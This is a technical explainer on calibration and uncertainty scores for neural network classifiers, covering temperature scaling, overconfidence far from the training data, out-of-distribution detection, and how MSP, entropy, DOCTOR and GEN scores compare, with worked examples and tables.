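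Suppose 100 validation photographs all have logits of 10, 5 and 0, and the labels are cat for 80 of them and dog for 20. The softmax probability of cat is 0.993, and the average loss is 1.007. A temperature of 2.90 minimizes the average loss, reducing it to 0.535, and gives probabilities of 0.826, 0.147 and 0.026. These are close to the observed frequencies of 0.80, 0.20 and 0, but they don't match exactly because a single temperature cannot set three probabilities independently.

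Guo and colleagues measured the expected calibration error with 15 bins before and after this step. Some of their results, in percent:

| Network | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Residual, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Residual, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Word averaging, 3 layers | Newsgroup posts | 8.0 | 4.1 |
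| Word averaging, 3 layers | Reuters stories | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The Reuters classifier was already well calibrated and had little to gain. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with an adjustable mixture of all the logits, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 CIFAR-100 validation images so badly that the calibration error of the 110-layer network rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. Giving each class its own scale and offset worked about as well as using one temperature for all classes, and the fitted scales were nearly equal. Most of the miscalibration in these networks therefore came from the overall scale of the logits.

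Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the classes for any input, so accuracy stays the same, but with more than two classes it can change how inputs rank against each other by confidence. It is still a standard recommendation, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective calibration method to apply after training. The guide also credits Guo and colleagues with showing overconfidence in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but they tested only convolutional, recurrent and word-averaging networks.

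### Whether current image classifiers are still overconfident

The 2017 results are out of date for recent large image classifiers, though they are often quoted as a fact about neural networks in general. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models tend to be underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 9.4%, while a Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and a calibration error of 3.8%. If all of ConvNeXt's error is underconfidence, its average MSP is about 77%. As in 2017, the more accurate network is the worse calibrated, but now its probabilities are too low.

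Training methods may explain the reversal. The common technique of label smoothing sets the training target for the labelled class to a value such as 0.9 instead of 1. The loss is then lowest at an output of 0.9, so a network that is right 99% of the time on such images still learns to output 0.9. The calibration figures alone don't show that this is the cause. Overconfidence also still occurs, as in Gogulapati's 18-layer network of 2026 on CIFAR-10. Anyone adopting a classifier today therefore has to measure whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Temperature scaling corrects both, using a temperature above 1 for overconfidence and below 1 for underconfidence.

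The measurement holds only for data like the validation set, so a temperature fitted on images from one hospital's scanner may not calibrate the model on images from another's. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test examples come from the same distribution. Most later work on calibration has tested methods under the same assumption, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). That study instead trained 420 models to examine realistic changes in the data, such as a new location or a different medical device.

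### Why confidence can grow without limit far from the data

An unfamiliar input can produce wider margins than any in the training set, so inflated training margins cannot explain every high probability. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for a large family of networks, this happens in almost every direction if the input is far enough from the training data.

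Their proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the network reduces to one linear formula plus constants. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula.

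Now multiply an input by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight ray. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so the ray can't leave a region and come back to it later. Because the number of regions is finite, the ray must end up in one region for good. From there on the logit of class k is

zₖ = α sₖ + aₖ

where the slope sₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change. The gap between classes k and j is α(sₖ − sⱼ) + (aₖ − aⱼ). If one class has the steepest slope, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and the MSP approaches 1.

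For example, suppose the constants are zero and the logits are 1, 0.5 and 0. The MSP is 0.51, which correctly indicates uncertainty. Multiplying the input by ten changes the logits to 10, 5 and 0 and raises the MSP to 0.993. The larger input may contain no new evidence for the class, since it has the same pattern and differs only in size.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The logits must be a piecewise linear function of the input. This covers ReLU and leaky ReLU units, convolutions, residual connections, and average or max pooling.
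- In the outer region where the ray ends, no two classes may have the same linear formula apart from the constant. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.
- The direction must not be one of the rare ones in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.
- Inputs must be able to grow without bound.

Temperature scaling does not prevent this. Setting T = 10 reduces the logits of 10, 5 and 0 back to 1, 0.5 and 0, but making the input ten times larger returns the MSP to 0.993. For any fixed temperature, a large enough α will still produce a high MSP.

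The softmax does not cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, each of these functions is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the same softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

### What the theorem means for real inputs

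The fourth condition fails for images because pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1 after rescaling. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, and they tested how far the problem carries over. They multiplied images of random noise until the network's MSP reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network, 9.9 for CIFAR-100, 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers and 1.5 for MNIST. Most of these scaled images have pixel values outside the allowed range, so they then projected every value back into it. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the projected images still had an MSP above 95%. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, about 88% of the values in a projected image are at the maximum. Such images are odd and very bright, but a camera could in principle record them.

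A more direct search within the range also succeeded. Starting from noise, the researchers changed each pixel by at most 0.3 to raise the MSP as far as possible. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images had a mean MSP of 1.000. The AUROC for telling them from real photographs was 3.5%, far below the chance level of 50%, because the network almost always gave them a higher MSP than it gave the photographs.

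To reduce this overconfidence, they added such worst-case noise to the training data and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on it. The CIFAR-10 network's test error barely changed, from 8.9% to 8.4%, and its mean MSP on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10. On photographs of house numbers, the mean MSP fell from 0.80 to 0.26 and the AUROC rose from 85 to 98. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data, the mean MSP stayed at 0.76 and the AUROC at 85. The factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45, but by the theorem, this training can't eliminate such a factor.

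The theorem matters more for data without natural limits, such as the laboratory values in a medical record. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that when one feature grows while the others stay fixed, as when someone misplaces the decimal point in a blood value, the MSP and the entropy each settle at a fixed value. Their condition is that, in the outer region, every class's logit responds at least slightly to every feature. If, in addition, no two classes respond equally to the growing feature, the MSP settles at 1. In one of their two-dimensional examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points did not meet the condition.

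The result extends to ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. The fixed value may not be a confident one for an ensemble. If half the networks end up giving cat a probability of 1 and the other half give dog a probability of 1, the average is 0.5 for each. But because the uncertainty stops changing as inputs grow, it may be no higher for an input a thousand times too large than for one ten times too large. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results hold for GELU units, which are common in language models and resemble a smoothed ReLU.

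### Why softmax confidence usually falls on unfamiliar images

The 2016 tests had already found the MSP useful for OOD detection, which suggests that these results do not describe typical unfamiliar inputs. Even the plain CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had a mean MSP of 0.95 on familiar test photographs, against 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on classrooms. In the studies that Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) reviewed in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, softmax confidence usually reached an AUROC between 75 and 99, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. Pearce and colleagues traced softmax confidence's success to two tendencies of trained networks.

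One reason unfamiliar inputs can still get lower confidence than familiar ones is the arrangement of the decision boundaries in the last layer. Each class has a weight vector, and its logit is high when the penultimate-layer features point in the same direction as that vector. Pearce and colleagues showed that, under simplifying assumptions, a regularised cross-entropy loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length and spread out evenly, and each class's features form a tight cluster along its own vector. With three classes, the vectors are 120 degrees apart. The features of familiar inputs then lie far from the origin in a few narrow directions. Confidence is lower in the large space between and behind these clusters, so an unfamiliar input can land almost anywhere in that space and still rank as less certain than the familiar ones.

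The weights of several trained networks came close to this ideal. The fit was looser with many classes, because related classes such as dog breeds share features. To test whether the arrangement matters, the experimenters trained small networks on three MNIST digits and used clothing images from Fashion MNIST as unfamiliar inputs. They fixed the last layer's weights in different patterns and let the other layers learn. All versions classified at least 99% of the digits correctly. The AUROC for detecting clothing was 98.6 with freely learned weights, 98.9 with the ideal arrangement, and between 69.5 and 73.6 with three deliberately poor arrangements. Since accuracy hardly changed, this is good evidence that the geometry itself affects detection, at least for a small network on an easy task.

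Good geometry is no use if unfamiliar inputs land inside the familiar clusters. The other tendency makes that less likely. A deep network learns to respond to the features that distinguish its training classes and to discard the rest. An unfamiliar image seldom contains those features at full strength or in the usual combinations, so its penultimate features tend to be weaker and to point in an unusual direction. Both changes lower the MSP. Pearce and colleagues combine them in a simplified formula, which assumes the ideal arrangement and treats all the losing classes alike:

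MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−s (1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here s is the length of the feature vector, or the strength of the learned features, and c is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the nearest class vector, which is 1 for a perfect match. With ten classes, s = 10 and c = 1, the MSP is 0.9999. Halving s lowers the MSP to 0.966, and also reducing c to 0.5 lowers it to 0.702. Weak features therefore act like a high temperature that varies from input to input.

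They illustrated the filtering with a network trained on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels. They drew about 134 million of the 2⁸¹ possible images at random. The few images with the highest MSP for each class were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digit. In another experiment, adding layers kept improving OOD detection long after accuracy had levelled off, as expected if depth strengthens the filter.

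Pearce and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, but they argue that it represents "far from the data" with magnified inputs, which are obvious outliers in a two-dimensional plot but rare among images, text and audio with a bounded range. A brighter digit, for example, is arguably still a familiar input. Their evidence comes from unrelated datasets that were not chosen to fool the network, so it doesn't cover inputs like the adjusted noise, which an adversary designs to get a high MSP.

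### Extrapolation and overlap

The MSP still misses many unfamiliar inputs, and Pearce and colleagues tried to measure two possible causes, extrapolation and feature overlap. In extrapolation, an unfamiliar input lands in an empty part of the feature space where the softmax happens to be confident. In feature overlap, it lands in the same place as familiar inputs. A score that measures how densely the training data fill each part of the feature space can detect extrapolation, because the region is empty, but not feature overlap.

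They trained a separate 18-layer residual network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. For each network they computed the AUROC of the MSP, of the entropy and of a density score from a mixture of Gaussian clusters fitted to the penultimate features. They attributed the density score's gain over entropy to extrapolation, and its remaining shortfall from 100 to overlap. The figures are in AUROC points, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

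| Training set | MSP | Entropy | Density | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 87.4 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.7 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 87.7 | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for the overlap on CIFAR-10, but the density score of 89.3 and the mean of 7.4 both require 10.7.)

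On average, overlap does more harm than extrapolation, which Pearce and colleagues believe goes against common intuition in the field. But extrapolation does about six times as much harm as overlap on the two simple greyscale datasets, while overlap does most of the harm on the three sets of colour photographs, especially CIFAR-100. Most real uses are closer to the photographs, so the colour results probably apply to them better than the greyscale results do.

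The extrapolation column also includes errors caused by ambiguous familiar inputs, which rightly have a low MSP and so are hard to tell from unfamiliar ones. The overlap column also includes any errors that arise because the Gaussian clusters describe the features poorly. The experimenters tuned this density model at length, but a better one could still move points from overlap to extrapolation. They also checked for saturation, the rounding of many MSPs to exactly 1, by dividing the logits by ten before computing the entropy, which made no difference for any of the five networks.

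Pre-training nearly eliminated both losses. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on satellite images, tumour tissue, pets, flowers or bean leaves had a mean AUROC of 99.0 with the MSP and 100.0 with the density score. These five subjects look very different, so part of the improvement must come from an easier test. In a fairer comparison, which Pearce and colleagues cite from earlier work, the training set was still CIFAR-10, and pre-training raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 77.6 to 83.8.

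### Which errors rescaling can repair

Inflated training margins mostly explain excessive probabilities on familiar inputs, such as an ordinary photograph of a dog classified as "cat" with probability 0.99. Temperature scaling can correct these probabilities on average, because the validation set contains similar mistakes. It does not identify which predictions are wrong, because it gives photographs with the same logits the same probabilities.

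Extrapolation explains confident predictions on inputs with extreme values, such as a reading from a faulty sensor that is a hundred times too large. A temperature fitted on normal readings does not prevent this overconfidence. Checking that each value lies in a plausible range would catch such inputs before the network processes them, but not an unfamiliar image whose pixels are all within range.

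Neither checking the range nor adjusting the output can find errors caused by overlap in the feature space. In one of Pearce and colleagues' examples, a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence because the digits landed in the same part of the feature space as the boots.

Suppose a boot and a digit both produce logits of 10, 5 and 0. The MSP is 0.993 for both inputs. A temperature of 2.9 lowers both values to 0.826, and a temperature of 10 lowers them to 0.506. Entropy, or any other formula that uses only the logits, also gives the two inputs the same score, and so does a second neural network that receives only the logits. Training that network on labelled examples of boots and digits could make it give these logits a lower confidence score, but the score would be just as low for the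 digit as for the boot.

The 18-layer network computes its ten CIFAR-10 logits from 512 penultimate features, so many different feature vectors produce the same logits. A detector that uses the features may therefore separate two inputs that have the same softmax probabilities. If the features are also the same, a detector would need an earlier layer, the input itself or another model to tell the inputs apart.

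## Maximum probability, margin and entropy with two classes and with more

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses one entry of the probability vector, while other uncertainty scores use several or all. With two classes, the usual scores all rank inputs from most to least certain in the same order. With three or more, they can rank the same inputs differently. How much this matters in practice depends partly on whether the aim is to find errors or unfamiliar inputs.

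### Four scores from one vector

In the table, p₁ is the largest probability and p₂ the second largest. The example is the photograph with probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox.

| Score | Formula | Example | One class certain | All K classes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | p₁ | 0.67 | 1 | 1/K |
| Probability margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p | 0.83 | 0 | log K |
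| One minus the sum of squares | 1 − Σ p² | 0.49 | 0 | 1 − 1/K |

A high MSP or margin means certainty, and a high value of either of the other two means uncertainty.

*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) uses one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, 1 − Σp², to decide which predictions to reject. This is the chance that a label drawn at random from the network's probabilities is wrong, if the true class independently follows the same probabilities. Granese and colleagues argue that the MSP discards potentially useful information because it ignores the other probabilities.

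### Why the scores agree when there are two classes

If the top probability is m, the other is 1 − m, so every score is a function of m alone:

probability margin = m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

1 − Σp² = 1 − m² − (1 − m)² = 2m(1 − m)

entropy = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m)

With two classes, the maximum probability m is at least one half, and the margin rises with m. The derivative of 2m(1 − m) is 2 − 4m, and the derivative of the entropy is log((1 − m)/m). Both are negative when m is above one half, so both scores fall as m rises. All four scores therefore put any set of predictions in the same order, from most to least certain. The AUROC, AUPR and AURC depend only on that order, so they are the same for all four scores.

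| MSP | Probability margin | 1 − Σp² | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.480 | 0.673 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.562 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

The scores are on different scales, so an engineer who switches from one to another has to convert the threshold. With two classes, accepting predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90 is the same as accepting those with an entropy of at most 0.325 nats.

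This equivalence is a useful check on published comparisons, and some results in *DOCTOR* fail it. In one experiment, Granese and colleagues trained simple two-class classifiers to separate points drawn from two overlapping clouds. For the wider clouds, they report an AUROC of 78 for 1 − Σp² and 70 for the MSP, and they attribute the gap to information that the MSP discards. But with two classes the MSP discards no information, because the second probability is always one minus the first.

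The likely cause is how the paper computes the AUROC. It counts correct and wrong rejections at evenly spaced thresholds instead of comparing every pair of scores. Most of a good classifier's scores are close together at one end of the range, where a coarse set of thresholds can't separate them. In the paper's appendix, increasing the number of thresholds from 10 to 10,000 on CIFAR-10 raised the AUROC of the MSP from 75.7 to 93.9 and that of 1 − Σp² from 69.8 to 93.7.

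A second version of DOCTOR uses the ratio (1 − m)/m, which falls as m rises and so gives the same ranking as the MSP for any number of classes. Yet its AUROC in the main CIFAR-10 results is 68.5, against 93.8 for the MSP. On Amazon fashion reviews, both versions of DOCTOR have an AUROC of 89.7 and the MSP has 87.4. Since the second version ranks the reviews exactly as the MSP does, the 2.3-point advantage can't come from using probabilities other than m.

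### How the scores disagree when there are three classes

Consider the vectors (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.45, 0.275, 0.275).

| Score | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.50 | 0.45 | second |
| Probability margin | 0.01 | 0.175 | first |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 1.07 | second |
| 1 − Σp² | 0.51 | 0.65 | second |

If these probabilities are accurate, the first prediction is wrong 50% of the time and the second 55% of the time, so the MSP ranks them correctly for error detection. The margin is more relevant to how easily the prediction could change. A tiny shift in the logits would swap the top two classes in the first vector, while the second would need a larger shift.

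The MSP and the entropy can also disagree about which prediction is more certain. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, compare two six-class vectors with the same MSP: (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with an entropy of 1.50, and (0.5, 0.46, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), with an entropy of 0.89. If the first vector's top probability is raised to 0.52 and the other five are lowered to 0.096 each, it becomes the more certain of the two by MSP, but its entropy is still 1.46, so it remains much less certain by entropy.

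Bilson and colleagues remark that the best prediction seems more obvious in the vector with five equal rivals, although that vector is at least as uncertain as the other by every measure they tried. Its margin is 0.40, compared with 0.04 for the other vector. Moving probability from one strong rival to many weak ones makes the winner clearer, so the margin rises, indicating less uncertainty. The entropy also rises, but this indicates more uncertainty, because more classes could be correct.

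Bilson and colleagues, writing for measurement scientists, compare seven measures that express the uncertainty of a classification as a single number. For a fixed number of classes, two are increasing functions of the entropy and two of 1 − Σp². Two more depend only on the MSP, except when classes tie for first place. The last, called the standard deviation from the mode, combines the MSP with the sum of squares. A user who only needs to rank predictions by uncertainty therefore has four distinct options.

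Distances between probability vectors give another kind of score. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, average the vectors of all correctly classified training examples of each class to get a centroid. They accept a new prediction only if its vector is closer to the centroid than any known error for that class. On MNIST, one image of a 6 had probabilities of 0.495 for 6 and 0.491 for 5. The classifier labelled it correctly, but its vector was closer to the centroid of the fives (0.696) than to the centroid of the sixes (0.697).

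The centroids in that test lay close to the corners of the space, where one class has probability 1. If a centroid is exactly at the corner, the squared distance is

(1 − m)² + Σ (other probabilities)² = 1 − 2m + Σp²

For the same MSP, a vector whose remaining probability is spread thinly over many classes has a smaller sum of squares. This makes it more certain when measured by distance to the centroid, because it is closer, but less certain when measured by 1 − Σp². Scores built from the MSP and the sum of squares can therefore change in opposite directions, and using the whole vector does not by itself settle how to treat the probabilities below the top one.

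### How far the entropy can vary at a given MSP

The MSP limits the entropy but does not determine it when there are more than two classes. Suppose the top probability is m. The remaining probability is 1 − m, and class k receives a share qₖ of it, so its probability is (1 − m)qₖ. Its term in the entropy is

−(1 − m)qₖ log((1 − m)qₖ) = −(1 − m)qₖ log(1 − m) − (1 − m)qₖ log qₖ

The shares add up to 1. Summing over the other classes and adding the term for the top class therefore gives

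entropy = [−m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m)] + (1 − m) × (entropy of the shares)

With K classes and maximum probability m, the entropy is the two-class entropy of m plus (1 − m) times the entropy of the other classes' shares of the remaining probability. The entropy of these shares is 0 if one class has all the remaining probability and log(K − 1) if all K − 1 classes have equal amounts. When m is at least one half, the total entropy therefore exceeds the two-class entropy by between 0 and (1 − m) log(K − 1). When m is below one half, the minimum excess is greater than 0, because a single class with all the remaining probability would exceed m. For example, with m = 0.4 the lowest possible entropy is 1.05 nats, from the probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), whereas the two-class formula gives 0.67 nats.

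The next table shows the range of each score when the MSP is 0.9.

| Score | One rival | Nine equal rivals (K = 10) | 999 equal rivals (K = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| 1 − Σp² | 0.180 | 0.189 | 0.190 |
| Probability margin | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

With a thousand classes, entropy has a wide enough range that it can rank the prediction less likely to be correct as the more certain one. A vector with 0.5 for each of two classes has an entropy of 0.69. A vector with 0.9 for one class and the rest spread evenly over the other 999 has an entropy of 1.02. Entropy therefore ranks the even split as more certain, although if the probabilities are accurate, that prediction is wrong half the time and the other is wrong only 10% of the time.

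DOCTOR's score, 1 − Σp², can't produce such a large reversal when the MSP is high, because squaring makes small probabilities negligible. A prediction with an MSP of 0.9 and the rest spread thinly over many classes scores 0.190, the same as a prediction with an MSP of 0.894 and the rest on one class. Near an MSP of 0.9, the score can therefore rank two predictions differently from the MSP only if their MSPs differ by less than about 0.006. With ten classes, a prediction with an MSP of 0.9 can have the same entropy as a two-way prediction with an MSP of about 0.77.

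### Temperature and the order of the predictions

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature T to correct the level of confidence, can also affect the ranking. If gₖ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of class k, then

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gₖ/T))

where the sum runs over all classes except the top one. With two classes there is only one gap, and a larger gap gives a higher MSP at any temperature. The ranking therefore never changes. With more classes the MSP depends on several gaps, and the temperature changes their relative influence.

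For example, suppose a four-class network computes gaps of 0.5, 10 and 10 for input A, where one class is close to the top class, and gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 for input B, where three classes are moderately close.

| Temperature | MSP of A | MSP of B | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | A |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | B |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.41 | B |

The order switches at a temperature of about 0.91. As the temperature approaches zero, the term with the smallest gap dominates the sum, so the MSP ranks inputs by their logit margin. At very high temperatures, exp(−gₖ/T) is close to 1 − gₖ/T, so the ranking depends on the total of the gaps, which is 20.5 for A and 4.5 for B. Temperature doesn't change the ranking by logit margin for any number of classes, because dividing all the logits by T divides every margin by T.

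Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) write in *GEN* that monotone transformations of the logits should not affect the AUROC of the MSP. Dividing the logits by a temperature is such a transformation, and it leaves the AUROC unchanged with two classes but can change it with more.

*DOCTOR* indicates how large the effect is in practice. It tests ODIN, a method that normally alters both the input and the temperature, with the input unchanged and a temperature of 1.3, which makes it the MSP at that temperature. For detecting errors, the AUROC rose from 93.8 to 94.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 86.9 to 87.1 on CIFAR-100. It stayed at 84.9 on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, and at 92.3 on house numbers. Some of the small gain may again come from the evenly spaced thresholds, because a higher temperature moves scores away from the crowded end of the range. These results suggest that a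 mild temperature changes the ranking very little, but an engineer who has fitted a temperature for calibration should still recompute the AUROC and the acceptance threshold.

### What the sum of squares adds to error detection

Granese and colleagues begin with the best possible rule for rejecting errors, which rejects a prediction when the true probability that it is wrong exceeds a threshold. If the softmax output equals the posterior, this probability is 1 − m, so the MSP already gives the best ranking. They prove a weaker result for 1 − Σp², which is that under the same condition the chance of error lies between 1 − √(Σp²) and 1 − Σp². For the vector (0.9, 0.1), these bounds are 0.09 and 0.18, while the chance of error is 0.10. When the output differs from the posterior, the bounds widen by an amount that depends on how much they differ. Their theory therefore gives no reason to prefer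 1 − Σp² when the probabilities are accurate, but the score may still work better when they are not.

Their experiments with trained image classifiers showed almost no difference. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for detecting errors on unmodified inputs.

| Test set | Classes | Accuracy | MSP | 1 − Σp² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| House numbers | 10 | 96 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
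| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 63 | 84.9 | 84.9 |

The gap doesn't grow with the number of classes, which is expected because 1 − Σp² has a narrow range when the MSP is high. The 0.2 gap on CIFAR-10 is also no larger than the errors the threshold grid can cause. With 10,000 thresholds, the MSP scores slightly higher on the same dataset in the appendix, 93.9 against 93.7.

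DOCTOR's larger gains come from a version that first changes each pixel slightly, in a direction computed from the gradient of the score. This raised the AUROC of 1 − Σp² to 95.2 on CIFAR-10, 93.0 on house numbers, 88.2 on CIFAR-100 and 86.1 on Tiny ImageNet. The improvement reflects real information about the network, but that information comes from running the network on the altered input, not from better use of the original probability vector. This version also requires the network's gradients, which a user who receives only the probabilities does not have.

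### Entropy and MSP on ten classes

Entropy can differ from the MSP much more than 1 − Σp² can, so it is a better test of whether the other probabilities help. Gogulapati found that entropy and the MSP gave almost the same AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network. The rank correlation between the two scores across the 10,000 test images rounded to 1.000, where 1 means identical orders.

The two rankings also gave nearly the same results in use. With either score, rejecting the least certain 20% of the images left 98 errors among the rest. Rejecting only 10% left 283 errors with the MSP and 281 with entropy. Gogulapati then used 1,000 separate labelled images to choose thresholds that keep the error rate below 5%, with a statistical guarantee. The MSP threshold accepted 8,480 test images, of which 175 were misclassified, and the entropy threshold accepted 8,482, of which 174 were misclassified.

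Gogulapati also combined the two scores with a logistic regression, which weights them to predict the chance of an error. Its AUROC was only 0.02 points higher than that of entropy and 0.05 points higher than that of the MSP. The 95% interval for its gain over the MSP, computed by resampling the test images, ran from −0.04 to +0.15 points, so the data show no reliable improvement. At a given entropy, the regression assigned a higher chance of error to a higher MSP, the opposite of what the MSP indicates on its own. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, as these do, a regression can give them strange individual weights and still make sensible predictions.

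Such close agreement is not surprising for this network. Its mean MSP was about 0.98, and at that level spreading the remaining probability over all nine rivals, rather than giving it all to one, adds at most 0.04 to the entropy. Also, 133 of the 708 errors were cats classified as dogs or the reverse. In such cases most of the remaining probability probably goes to one rival, and the scores then agree almost as they do with two classes.

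The study covers only one network, trained once on one set of clean photographs in ten classes, and Gogulapati warns against interpreting the tiny differences between the scores. The result is a reasonable guide for similar classifiers, but it doesn't show what happens when a network chooses among hundreds of classes or receives unfamiliar inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and many classes

Entropy is slightly but consistently better than the MSP at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Generative Cross-Entropy* reports the AUROC of both scores for six groups of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Entropy was ahead in all six groups, by 0.15 to 0.24 points with CIFAR-100 photographs as the OOD inputs and by 0.24 to 0.54 points with house numbers. These leads are often smaller than the variation in a group's AUROC between training runs, but both scores use the same networks, and a lead in all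 twelve comparisons is unlikely to be chance.

Entropy's lead over the MSP can be larger with more classes. In the tests by Pearce and colleagues, entropy was 0.3 points ahead when the training set was CIFAR-10 and 2.0 points ahead when it was CIFAR-100. The number of classes is not the only influence, since the lead was 1.3 points on Fashion MNIST, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10. One plausible explanation for the larger lead with more classes is that an ambiguous familiar photograph usually resembles one or two other classes strongly, while an unfamiliar one resembles many classes slightly. The two photographs could have the same MSP, but the unfamiliar one would have higher entropy.

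If so, a score that gives more weight to small probabilities might do better still. The Rényi entropies, a family of scores with one setting α, make this weight adjustable:

Rényi entropy = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi entropy becomes the ordinary entropy. At α = 2 it is the collision entropy, −log Σp², which gives the same ranking as DOCTOR's score. As α grows without limit, it approaches −log p₁, which gives the same ranking as the MSP and depends only on the top probability. Lowering α therefore makes the ranking depend more on the smallest probabilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes the Rényi and collision entropies among its OOD scores.

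GEN, the score that Liu and colleagues proposed for OOD detection, follows the same idea with a different formula:

Σ p^γ (1 − p)^γ

where γ is between 0 and 1 and the sum covers only the M largest probabilities. With γ = 1 and all classes included, this would be Σp(1 − p), which is DOCTOR's 1 − Σp². With two classes it is 2(m(1 − m))^γ, which falls as m rises above one half, so GEN too then gives the same ranking as the MSP.

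A small γ makes the score very sensitive to probabilities near 0. At γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.50 to the sum, more than half the 0.87 from a class with a probability of 0.5. The score changes little in the middle of the range, where raising a probability from 0.3 to 0.5 adds only about 0.015. Bilson and colleagues, who call the same formula the "α-quadratic entropy", state that it is insensitive when the exponent is close to zero, but this is true only in the middle of the range. A confident classifier's probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, where the score changes fastest.

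The next table compares two vectors with an MSP of 0.99. In one, a single class has the remaining 0.01, and in the other, ten classes have 0.001 each.

| Score | One rival | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 − Σp² | 0.0198 | 0.0199 |
| Entropy | 0.056 | 0.079 |
| GEN, γ = 0.1 | 1.26 | 5.64 |

This sensitivity is a problem when there are many classes, because the smallest probabilities may be little more than noise. If 999 classes each have a probability of one in a million, they contribute 251 to the full sum at γ = 0.1. If each has a probability of one in ten million, they contribute 199. This difference of 52 comes from probabilities that add up to less than 0.001, while the ten most likely classes together can contribute at most 8.7. Liu and colleagues therefore keep only the top M classes, which made the score robust in their simulations.

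They tested GEN on six image classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, including convolutional networks and transformers, and report an average AUROC at least 3.5% higher than that of several other methods that need no retraining. For one transformer, Swin, they compare GEN with the energy score, the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which depends on the size of the logits as well as their differences. On four sets of unfamiliar images, GEN's AUROC ranged from 84.5 to 97.3 and was 2.1 to 6.6 points higher than the energy score's.

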